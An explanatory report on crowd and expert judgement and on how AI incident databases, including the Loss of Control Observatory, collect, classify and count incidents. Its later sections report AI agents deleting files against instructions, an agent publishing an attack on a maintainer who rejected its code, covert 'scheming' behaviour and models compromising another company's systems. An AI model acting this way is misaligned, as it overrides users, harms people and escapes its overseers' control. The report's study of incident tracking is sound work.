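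After the first phase, Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform* reported that the system had, "in the right conditions", improved the quality of analysis by more than one standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average report from the platform would be better than about 84% of the comparison reports. This is a large effect, but the lab was testing its own platform. IARPA chose only SWARM for the second phase, which is some independent support. The University of Melbourne's *SWARM 2018 Challenge* describes a further test in which teams of professional analysts competed with teams from the public on fictional problems, such as who had carried out a bombing. IARPA ended the programme in February 2020.

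Quality here meant quality of reasoning, or whether the arguments supported the conclusion, which people find hard to judge. US agencies use an official rating scale, but *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, by researchers at Melbourne, reports that individual raters using it agree poorly. Averages of several raters' scores are more consistent, but it is unclear whether the scale measures reasoning.

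A well-argued report can also be wrong, and the same project estimated how often. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, gave teams of 5 to 21 people 48 hours to solve problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles and working out where a photograph was taken. The teams wrote 279 explanations, and raters chose the better-argued of two explanations of the same problem. When one team's answer was more accurate, untrained raters preferred its explanation 62.2% of the time and people with experience of teaching logic or critical thinking did so 74.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

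So even the experts preferred the argument for the less accurate answer about a quarter of the time. Most of these problems included all the information needed to solve them. AI incidents rarely do, so good reasoning is probably an even weaker guide to the truth about them. Raters also tended to prefer explanations from larger teams, and the experts did so in up to 85% of their comparisons. That fits the idea that more people find more mistakes, but the raters were judging how convincing the explanations were.

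Marcoci and colleagues also planned to test whether teams are more accurate when their members work alone first. Half the teams could not communicate for the first 24 hours, while the others could share answers from the start. They left the result out of this paper because it had no bearing on whether the rating method worked.

### What Wikipedia's record adds

Wikipedia offers better evidence about whether joint drafting gets facts right. For Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in *Nature* in 2005, specialists reviewed 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopedia Britannica* without knowing which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica called the exercise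 badly flawed, partly because some reviewers had received edited or combined extracts, but *Nature* stood by it. The comparison is old and small, but it suggests that volunteers could come close to the accuracy of an expert-written encyclopedia on scientific subjects.

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu tested Wikipedia on a harder subject, American politics, in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018). They compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Britannica, measuring slant by counting phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted, mostly towards the Democrats, but the gap was smaller for more heavily revised articles. Much of the gap came from Wikipedia's articles being longer, since the slant per word was similar.

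An article's quality also seems to depend on who edits it. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from the liberal and conservative pages they had worked on, then examined more than 200,000 articles. Politically mixed teams produced better articles than teams that leaned one way or consisted of moderates. The advantage was largest for political articles but also appeared in articles on social issues and science. Mixed teams argued longer on the discussion pages and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules on sources and neutrality.

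That study used Wikipedia's own grades to measure quality. The grades reward coverage, sourcing and balance, so a good grade is only indirect evidence of accuracy. The researchers also didn't assign editors to teams, so good articles may attract editors from both sides, or people who can tolerate opponents may be better editors.

Wikipedia's method suits the parts of an AI incident record that published sources can settle, such as what a company announced or which model an agent used. An editor who is wrong about these will eventually have to give way. No source can settle whether AI has a 1% or 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Wikipedia's editors deal with such disputes by describing each side's view. That is right for an encyclopedia but doesn't give a regulator an estimate. Wikipedia's errors also survive longer on pages that few people read, and most entries in an incident database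 will have far fewer readers than an article on Congress.

### When seeing other people's answers helps

Experiments on social influence replace the draft with a number, which makes it easier to see how reading it affects the next contributor's judgement. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), by Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues, reports the best-known of these experiments, which involved 144 students in Zurich. The students worked in groups of 12 on questions about geography and crime in Switzerland, such as the number of murders in a given year. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average and some saw everyone's estimates.

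When students saw other people's answers, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate didn't become more accurate. The truth was also more likely to fall near the edge of the group's range or outside it, so the range would have been a misleading measure of uncertainty.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online, put those who could see others' answers into networks of 40, and let them revise their estimates twice. In some networks everyone had four neighbours and saw their average answer, and the average estimate of the whole network became more accurate. In others one central person influenced everyone else, and the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

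A small example shows how both results can arise. Suppose five people estimate what percentage of an agent's deletions a safeguard would have prevented. Their answers are 38, 50, 60, 70 and 82, which average 60, and the correct figure is 40.

| What happens next | Revised estimates | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 49, 55, 60, 65, 71 | 60 |
| The most accurate people move least | 38, 52.5, 60, 65, 65.5 | 56.2 |
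| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 82 | 60, 66, 71, 76, 82 | 71 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 38 | 38, 44, 49, 54, 60 | 49 |

In the first row, the answers move closer together but the average stays the same, which is roughly what happened in Zurich. In the second row, people who are nearly right keep their answers while the others move towards them. Becker and colleagues found this pattern, as participants with more accurate first answers revised them less. The last two rows show a network with one person at the centre, where the result depends on who that person is.

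The shape of the network can't be the whole explanation, because nobody was central in the Zurich groups either. The result depends on whether the people who resist influence are the ones who are right. That is plausible when people are guessing quantities, because someone who knows the subject will also be surer of the answer. It is less plausible for AI risk, where a person may refuse to change their mind because of a long-held opinion or an employer's interests.

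Whoever writes the first draft of a wiki page is close to being the person at the centre, since everyone else starts by reading it. A manager can also take that position. *Lessons Learned* (2011), which draws on more than 100 wiki projects at Mercyhurst, warns that managers who comment on every statement or keep editing other people's work discourage analysts from contributing. The page may then contain little beyond the manager's own views.

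Yes-or-no decisions made in sequence are even more fragile. Suppose reviewers decide one after another whether an AI system contributed to some harm. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. The first two reviewers say no. The third reviewer's evidence points to yes, but two verdicts outweigh one piece of evidence, so the third sensibly says no as well. That verdict adds no information, so the fourth reviewer is in the same position as the third, and everyone from then on says no whatever their own evidence.

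Economists call this an information cascade. The first two reviewers are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they disagree, the next two effectively start again. The group therefore eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If 101 reviewers decided independently, their majority vote would almost never be wrong. The reviewers have the same evidence in both cases, but in a cascade most of them never reveal it.

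### Community Notes

X, the social network, has a system that lets contributors see one another's work but doesn't count every vote equally. Contributors to Community Notes write short corrections or added context for misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. A note appears under the post for everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues set out the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title. Its core is a prediction of how each person will rate each note:

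predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. The second, i_u, is how generous rater u tends to be. In the last term, f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a line that the software infers from who has liked which notes. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. On X, this line has largely matched the division between left and right.

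The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own score, which measures how helpful people find the note beyond what the baseline, their generosity and their viewpoint explain. The software chooses all the values so that the predictions fit the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on i_n than on the positions, so when only one side likes a note, the software fits those ratings using the positions rather than a higher i_n. In the basic version, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

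Suppose a post claims that an AI agent destroyed a small company. Note A says the owner restored the database from a backup the same day and links to the owner's statement. Note B says the AI developer is lying about how often this happens. The baseline is 0.2, the raters all have average generosity (0), and their positions are either +0.8 or −0.8.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's own score | 0.5 | 0.2 |
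| Note's position | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predicted rating from people at +0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from people at −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average if 90% of raters are at +0.8 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Note B has the higher average because most raters share its viewpoint. But its own score is only 0.2, so it stays hidden, while Note A appears.

The notes that pass seem to be mostly accurate, although opponents can agree on something false. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. The crowd gets some help from professional fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that contributors relied on fact-checkers' work up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested.

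The process that produces this accuracy also keeps most notes from appearing. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes submitted since 2021 had not reached the public. Those that did took an average of 14 days in 2025, down from over 100 days in 2022. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, that a note cut later reposts by 46% and later likes by 44%. The delay matters because many posts had already done most of their spreading by the time a note appeared.

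Requiring raters from opposing sides to agree makes it harder for one side to push its notes through, but easier for a few people to block a note. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues simulated this in *Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). They found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted, and that the system hid many helpful notes even without an attack. Because the raters were simulated, the study doesn't measure how often anyone exploits this weakness.

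AI may shorten the delay. In July 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes, while people continued to rate them. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker tested an AI note writer on X for three months in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Raters with different political views rated its notes higher than human notes on the same posts. This favors the method, but a helpful rating doesn't establish that a note is accurate, and fluent writing may partly explain the higher ratings. Human raters also have limited time, so a large number of AI-written notes could leave each note with fewer ratings.

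In a disputed AI incident, this system would probably do well at supplying a missing fact that both sides can check, such as the backup in Note A. It would probably publish nothing about whether the developer or the user was to blame, because raters who distrust AI companies would disagree with raters who admire them. Publishing nothing is often reasonable on a social network, but an incident database has to classify the case, even if only as "disputed".

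If the software has placed people on the line mainly using arguments about party politics, their positions may not show who distrusts AI companies. Suppose that left-wing and right-wing AI enthusiasts both like a note that blames the user. The software would count this as agreement across the political divide and might publish the note, even though everyone who liked it was on the same side of the dispute about AI. A database that borrowed this method would have to estimate its raters' positions from AI cases, which would require many ratings from the same people.

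### Safeguards for a shared record

The simplest protection against cascades is to collect each person's judgement before showing them anyone else's. Delphi studies do this in their first round, and a wiki could do it by asking reviewers for a cause, a severity rating and a probability before they see the draft. The organisers should also keep these first answers after reviewers revise them. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (2021) found that combining forecasters' initial and final estimates made the team's forecasts more accurate than using the final ones alone, even though the final estimates came after discussion. But those forecasters had done most of their analysis before giving a first answer, and a reviewer's first impression after reading a headline would be much less useful.

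Contributors who disagree need a place to write where other editors can't delete their objections. Andrus wanted blogs for this purpose, and SWARM keeps rival drafts until the group has rated them. For an incident record, a short signed objection beside the main text may be enough if the objector states what evidence would settle the matter. The volunteer who suspected the maintenance script could then ask for the script's log, and a later reader who has the log could answer.

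A visible edit history shows readers how a text reached its present form. The US State Department set up its wiki, Diplopedia, without anonymous editing, partly because vandalism on Wikipedia had worried officials. Every change could be traced to an employee (Bronk and Smith, *Diplopedia Imagined*, 2010). Using real names discourages abuse, but it can also discourage junior employees from contradicting senior ones, which is one reason SWARM uses pseudonyms. An incident database could use real names for factual changes and pseudonyms for severity ratings.

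Few readers will search through a long edit history, so the page itself should show the most important disagreements. Suppose five reviewers independently rate the severity of a database deletion 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 out of 5, and after discussion the page calls it "moderate". The page should still show the 5 and the reason for it, perhaps that only this reviewer noticed the database held hospital records.

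## How AI incident databases turn submitted reports into records

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, but only its editors can publish a record based on it. This differs from a wiki, where any contributor can rewrite a page. The database began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

Most of these reports come from a small group of people. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, an average of about 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. Most contributors submit an article they happen to have read, though some run searches or set up keyword alerts. What a hundred or so people read therefore probably has a large influence on what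 the database contains.

### From a news article to a record

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated errors. Atherton and McGregor use the motion as an example in their October 2026 guide for the database's editors. Someone who reads about the motion can submit an article through an online form, with its full text, author, dates and web address. Editors remove advertisements and menus but don't change the wording, because the article is the evidence for the record.

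An editor then checks five things: that the article describes a specific event, that the event involved an identifiable AI system, that the system helped cause the harm, that the harm or near harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience, and that the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The motion counts as an incident because the errors reached a court. If a colleague had caught them in a private draft, editors would normally have treated the case as a product error or an issue. Even thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline don't make an incident, unless the outage has an effect such as interrupting emergency care.

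Before creating a record, editors check whether one already exists for the same event. Later articles about a judge's sanction or the firm's apology belong with the original record. A similar motion from another firm is a separate event. Editors can call it a variant, meaning a repeat of a known incident, only if it involved the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. If either firm hasn't disclosed which AI tool it used, editors would usually just link the two records as related.

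The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor adds "allegedly" or "reportedly" to claims in a pending lawsuit and to allegations that a company settled without admitting wrongdoing. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editor can state it as fact. The editor names the AI's developer only if a source does, and Atherton and McGregor warn against guessing the developer from a law firm's list of clients. The editor records the date of the event and uses the article's publication date only as a last resort.

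The database records allegations without deciding whether they are true. This makes the work possible, because volunteers can't demand a company's logs or question witnesses. But to apply the causal test, editors still have to form a view on what the AI did, even if they rely entirely on press reports. A record therefore means that an editor found an allegation specific and well-sourced enough to include. It doesn't establish that the event happened as described.

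Records can change when new facts come out. If a video that a newspaper called a deepfake turns out to be genuine, editors should note the doubt in the record, reclassify it or remove it. This depends on someone noticing the correction, which may get much less coverage than the original story.

### Human editors and automated selection

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also relies on public submissions and human editors. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) lists the repository's six steps: detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish. Editors assess a report's relevance, impact, credibility and volume before adding it to an online spreadsheet, which people can read, edit or comment on depending on their level of access. The OECD monitor draws on news articles rather than waiting for submissions.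 A commercial news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as describing an incident, a hazard or neither.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds reports | The public | The public and the repository's contributors | News-monitoring software |
| Who selects them | Human editors | Human editors | Language models |
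| What it covers | Incidents, with issues kept separate | Incidents and controversies | Incidents and hazards |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (2026) | Over 1,100 entries (July 2023) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |

The OECD's system covers far more news than volunteers could read, but it makes mistakes that an editor would probably catch. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so an article published a week after others about the same event may become a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that the system also includes general stories about trends. *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that language models also fill in details that experts might otherwise supply, such as who was affected.

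Human editing also makes records inconsistent between databases. Dixon and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC defined harm differently and collected different information about each case. AIAAIC, for example, separates harm to the organisation that built or used the AI from harm to everyone else. Researchers who want to combine the two databases have to reclassify the cases themselves.

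### Harms that do not fit into one record

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents to find which ones gave editors trouble. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. The editors could have given each family its own record, but the database lists the scandal as one incident.

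Other harms repeat so often that editors can't separate them. One investigation into Tesla's Autopilot covered more than a dozen fatal accidents, and reports on such cases often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another. Popular chatbots make this worse because even a rare error can affect thousands of people.

Some harms have no identifiable victim. One record concerns evidence that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues thought this could harm society even if no single viewer was clearly harmed, and the database included it as an incident. Under the October 2026 guide, editors should label a study an issue if it shows only an overall pattern without identifiable events, so a similar study might not be recorded as an incident today.

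Many facts are also missing. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to editors, such as a company's private logs, from information that nobody can recover, perhaps because the system never kept logs. Compulsory reporting would help only with the first kind. Because facts may be missing, annotators using one of the database's classification schemes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, label each suggested cause "known" or "potential" and record their reasons beside the relevant passage. Later reviewers can change the label.

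The 2022 proposal for a separate tier of issues was partly meant to address these difficulties. McGregor and colleagues pointed out that the facial recognition system at Israeli checkpoints might fail the causal test, because human guards could impose similar harms without it. Classing the reports as an issue would keep them in the database without settling that question. They also hoped that a lower tier would encourage companies to disclose problems, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, before it was decided whether those problems were incidents.

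### How closely human classifiers agree

Once a record exists, annotators classify it by features such as type of harm, cause and severity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed one of the most careful procedures. Two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and a random sample gets a further check, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. Of 100 incidents in that dataset, the annotators recorded actual harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and marked 44 as unclear. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because the annotators' cultural and personal experiences differ.

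Three studies measured such disagreement. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 incidents involving children, most from the OECD monitor. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) examined workplace incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same ten incidents. The table shows how closely two people agreed before discussing their answers.

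| Incidents | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at work | Whether a language model had correctly identified the tasks involved | 0.89 (kappa) |
| 150 involving children | Type of harm | 0.73 (alpha) |
| 150 involving children | Main cause of failure | 0.67 (alpha) |
| 150 involving children | Whether to flag a possible worst case | 0.58 (kappa) |
| 10 of various types | Risk level under the EU's AI Act | 0.56 (weighted kappa) |
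| 10 of various types | Severity of harm | 0.31 (weighted kappa) |

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as kappa but can handle missing answers and more than two raters. The weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 on an incident counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. The three measures are not strictly comparable.

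The highest agreement figure comes from the least demanding test. In the workplace study, both researchers judged whether they agreed with a language model's answers, so they had seen the same suggestions. They might have agreed with each other less if they had started from the news reports alone.

One incident in the children's study shows why careful people disagree about causes. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The scheme allowed only one main cause per incident, and Jiao and colleagues chose unreliable software. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded, so another coder could reasonably have chosen poor oversight.

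By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about causes provisional. They attributed 1,076 of the 1,331 incidents to misuse or to how people deployed and governed the AI, and only 196 to the model's own technical failures. This broad finding is probably more reliable than the alpha of 0.67 suggests, because coders had most trouble telling malicious use from improper use, and violations of social norms from violations of rules. Such mistakes move incidents within the larger group without changing its total much.

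Agreement was lowest for severity, although a sample of ten incidents makes the figure very imprecise. The low agreement fits the argument that severity depends partly on values. If two experts reading the same reports often disagree about how bad an incident was, one expert's severity rating deserves little weight.

### The MIT tracker's language-model classifier

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify everything in the AI Incident Database. One recent export contained 1,498 incidents with 30 severity ratings each, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). Two people could hardly keep up with those 44,940 ratings by hand.

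*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the classifier works. First, the model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns categories of risk and cause. It then rates severity in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. It bases these ratings only on the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, which people can check.

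Separating the steps should make the severity rating less sensitive to an alarming headline, but any mistake in the list carries over to the rating. If the first step omits the fact that a user had backups, the second can't account for it. Early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a 0-to-5 scale.

The 2026 pilot tested eight language models, all since superseded by newer versions. The two human reviewers discussed their differences and reached a consensus on each rating. The MIT AI Incident Tracker team then compared each model's agreement with this consensus to the two reviewers' initial agreement with each other. Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' initial agreement on severity, cause and broad type of risk. On risk level under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than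 chance would predict.

This comparison favours the models. Suppose two reviewers each independently answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. They will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If their discussions always lead to the right answer, a model that is also right 80% of the time will agree with the consensus 80% of the time. It would appear to beat the humans by 12 points, even though all three are equally accurate. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer separately, or compare a third reviewer with the consensus.

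The team improved the results on EU risk levels by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' errors and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classification schemes. But the team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. The team plans to check this on a larger set and to hold back some human-reviewed incidents.

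Other comparisons give mixed results. In the workplace study, a language model's answers agreed well with the two researchers' consensus (kappa 0.76). In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a researcher who had not seen the models' answers judged whether each of 100 incidents involved people relying too much on AI, and agreed with the models on 78 (kappa 0.53). Language models thus seem good enough to sort incidents into broad groups for a researcher to examine, but the evidence doesn't yet support relying on their severity ratings for individual incidents.

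### Crowds and experts on the same incidents

There appears to be no published trial in which a crowd and an expert panel rated the same AI incidents. The classification studies compare a few researchers with one another or with language models, so they do not show whether 200 volunteers would rate severity better or worse than six specialists.

The closest study examines a ranking of language model security risks by OWASP, an open community of software security specialists. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared the community's vote with a large collection of incidents and found a kappa of only 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. The incident data is also a weak standard for judging the vote, because a single reviewer, the project's author, checked the 1,200 incidents used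 to calibrate the classifier and overruled the language models' consensus on 553 of them. Low agreement could mean that the voters were wrong, that the data was wrong, or that the most common problems aren't the most dangerous ones.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) directly compared crowd raters with experts on harmful images and found that the crowd's scores followed severity less closely for biased images than for sexual or violent ones. Because the study used expert labels as the standard, it could show where the crowd differed from the experts but not who was right. Experts' own values may also affect their answers about bias.

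A better trial would use self-driving car crashes. Organisers could give a crowd and an expert panel the same press reports about them, ask both groups what happened and how serious it was, and score the factual answers against the collision reports that California requires. Half of each group would work alone, to show how much discussion helps.

### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

Better classification can't recover incidents that nobody submitted, so Dixon and Frase argue for combining three sources. Under mandatory reporting, companies must disclose certain incidents. Under voluntary reporting, organisations and professionals are invited to disclose others. Under citizen reporting, the public, journalists and watchdogs can submit what they find.

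Their best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from medicine. New York State's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme collected 176 from the state over about the same period. The voluntary scheme concentrated on deaths and severe or permanent harm, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference on its own. Car safety offers a similar example. Between 2016 and 2021, the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. After it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, it recorded 522 in under two years. This comparison is looser, because an investigation takes more work than a report and more such cars were on the road by then.

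Citizen reports are still useful where reporting is compulsory, because companies can miss their own incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in summer 2026, and that other developers soon identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A legal duty to report would not have revealed incidents the developers hadn't noticed. The US road safety regulator also uses drivers' complaints to help find defects and start recalls.

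Existing legal duties to report cover only a small share of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues summarised these duties as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish these reports. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over an AI. The loss of Shumer's files would almost certainly fall outside both state laws.

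Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duties anywhere else, but Dixon and Frase had described Chinese rules that require AI service providers to report violations to the authorities. The accounts may differ because a rule violation isn't the same as a harmful incident.

Reporting places a burden on both companies and regulators. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and recommend shared infrastructure to reduce the burden, along with strict conflict-of-interest standards. They also note that developers of open models often can't see how their models are used after others download them, so the duty to report should extend to businesses that deploy AI. That would produce many more reports to read. The AI Incident Database's editors took about eight years to work through their first 6,173 reports, and a law covering minor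 harms could bring in that many very quickly. Regulators would then probably need variants and automatic classifiers, while human editors focus on the serious or doubtful cases.

Confidentiality problems are harder to solve with money. An agent's logs may be the best evidence of why it deleted a database, but they can contain customers' data and trade secrets. Dixon and Frase found that organisations struggled to share information about cybersecurity threats, partly because they didn't know what they were allowed to disclose. One compromise is to give regulators the full evidence and publish only a few standard facts. Jiao and colleagues suggest standard facts for incidents involving children, such as the child's age band and whether the child was using the AI or only appeared in an image it made.

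A report that helps engineers fix a product can also help an injured customer sue its maker. McGregor thinks this makes reports of accidents and malfunctions politically harder to collect than reports of security flaws, which companies already cooperate to fix. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues suggested that regulators waive penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly. This would remove only part of the risk, because customers could still sue. Protecting companies from lawsuits as well would encourage more reports but make it harder for victims to get compensation. McGregor notes that governments use a lot of AI and have their own interest in knowing when it fails. They could start by collecting reports from their own departments.

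## What pooled incident counts can and cannot show

The number of AI incidents that people report is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of AI use × harm rate × reporting rate

The harm rate is the share of uses that cause harm, and the reporting rate is the share of incidents that anyone reports. Suppose people run 10 million coding-agent sessions in a month, one session in 10,000 destroys something the user needed, and users report 2% of those losses. That makes 1,000 losses and 20 reports. A year later, people run 20 million sessions a month at the same harm rate, but users report 5% of losses, perhaps because they learned where to post from a famous case. That makes 2,000 losses and 100 reports. The number of reports has risen fivefold because usage doubled and the reporting rate rose 2.5-fold. If the harm rate had halved over the year, the number of reports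 would still have risen 2.5-fold.

If the 100 reports are true and distinct, at least 100 losses happened. Calculating the harm rate also requires the amount of use and the reporting rate. If the reporting rate stays the same, though, dividing the growth in reports by the growth in use gives the change in the harm rate, even when the reporting rate is unknown.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

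The Loss of Control Observatory is the largest attempt to pool users' accounts of AI misbehaviour. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the prototype, which searched X for signs of scheming, in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the AI's users or developers don't share. A post can rarely prove scheming, so they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI acts against its user's wishes or hides what it is doing. For example, an agent that deletes files after being told not to can qualify without any sign of a secret plan.

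The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "sabotage" or "yikes"), and include an image or a link to a shared chat.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts found by the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
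| Distinct incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The screening model had instructions to keep anything borderline. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images and scored the evidence. A score of 1 means an ordinary error or a misunderstanding, and 2 means an unsupported claim. A score of 3 or 4 means there is some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible. A post gets 5 if a transcript or screenshot makes a scheming-related explanation more likely than an innocent one, even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is a little doubtful. Scores of 7 and above are for cases that would concern a sceptical safety researcher. The model had to choose the lower score when unsure.

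Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left only 182. The scale combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a 5 can mean strong evidence of something minor or weak evidence of something serious. None of the incidents scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which didn't call for anything like that.

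Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two expert reviewers scored each post, with a weighted kappa of 0.70. Nine language models then scored every post three times. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the reviewers' consensus, at 0.77, so the team used it. As in the MIT tracker's pilot, comparing a model with a consensus makes the model look better than it is. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also favours one that scored well by chance.

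The bigger problem is that a sample of 52 is too small to reveal rare errors, which matter here because only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model gave a 5 to just one in 500 of the posts that didn't deserve it, this would add about 365 false reports, or 41% of the 895. The team could measure this error rate by having people review a random sample of the posts that passed.

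### Why the count rose

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the period and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same time, the number of posts that passed screening rose only 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore argue that more talk about AI can't explain the rise in incidents. Their statistical tests also make chance a very unlikely explanation.

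The comparison rules out the simplest alternative, that people were posting more about everything to do with AI. It leaves a 2.9-fold rise (4.9 / 1.7) to explain, and growing use of agents could account for all of it. The posts that passed screening concern every kind of AI, including chatbots that have no access to anyone's files. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal agents, and several models built for coding agents came out during the same five months. If people ran three times as many agent sessions in February as in October, incidents would have tripled with no change in the rate of harm per session, even if complaints about chatbots grew slowly. Incidents should therefore be compared with the number of agent sessions, which only the companies have.

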